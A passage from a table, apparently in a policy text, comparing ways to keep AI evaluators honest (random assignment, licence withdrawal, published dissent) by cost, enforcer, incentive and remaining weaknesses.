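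| Random assignment | Developers pay a levy; no penalty for a false certificate | A public body | The draw sets the panel | Exclusion of small evaluators | Shared blind spots remain |
| Licence withdrawal | The evaluator, through lost work | The licensing body | Only those at fault lose licences | Money tied up in advance | Needs checks and proof |
| Published dissent | The developer, through lost trust | Customers and courts | Hiding every refusal means bribing every refuser | Proof of fault | Shared blind spots remain |
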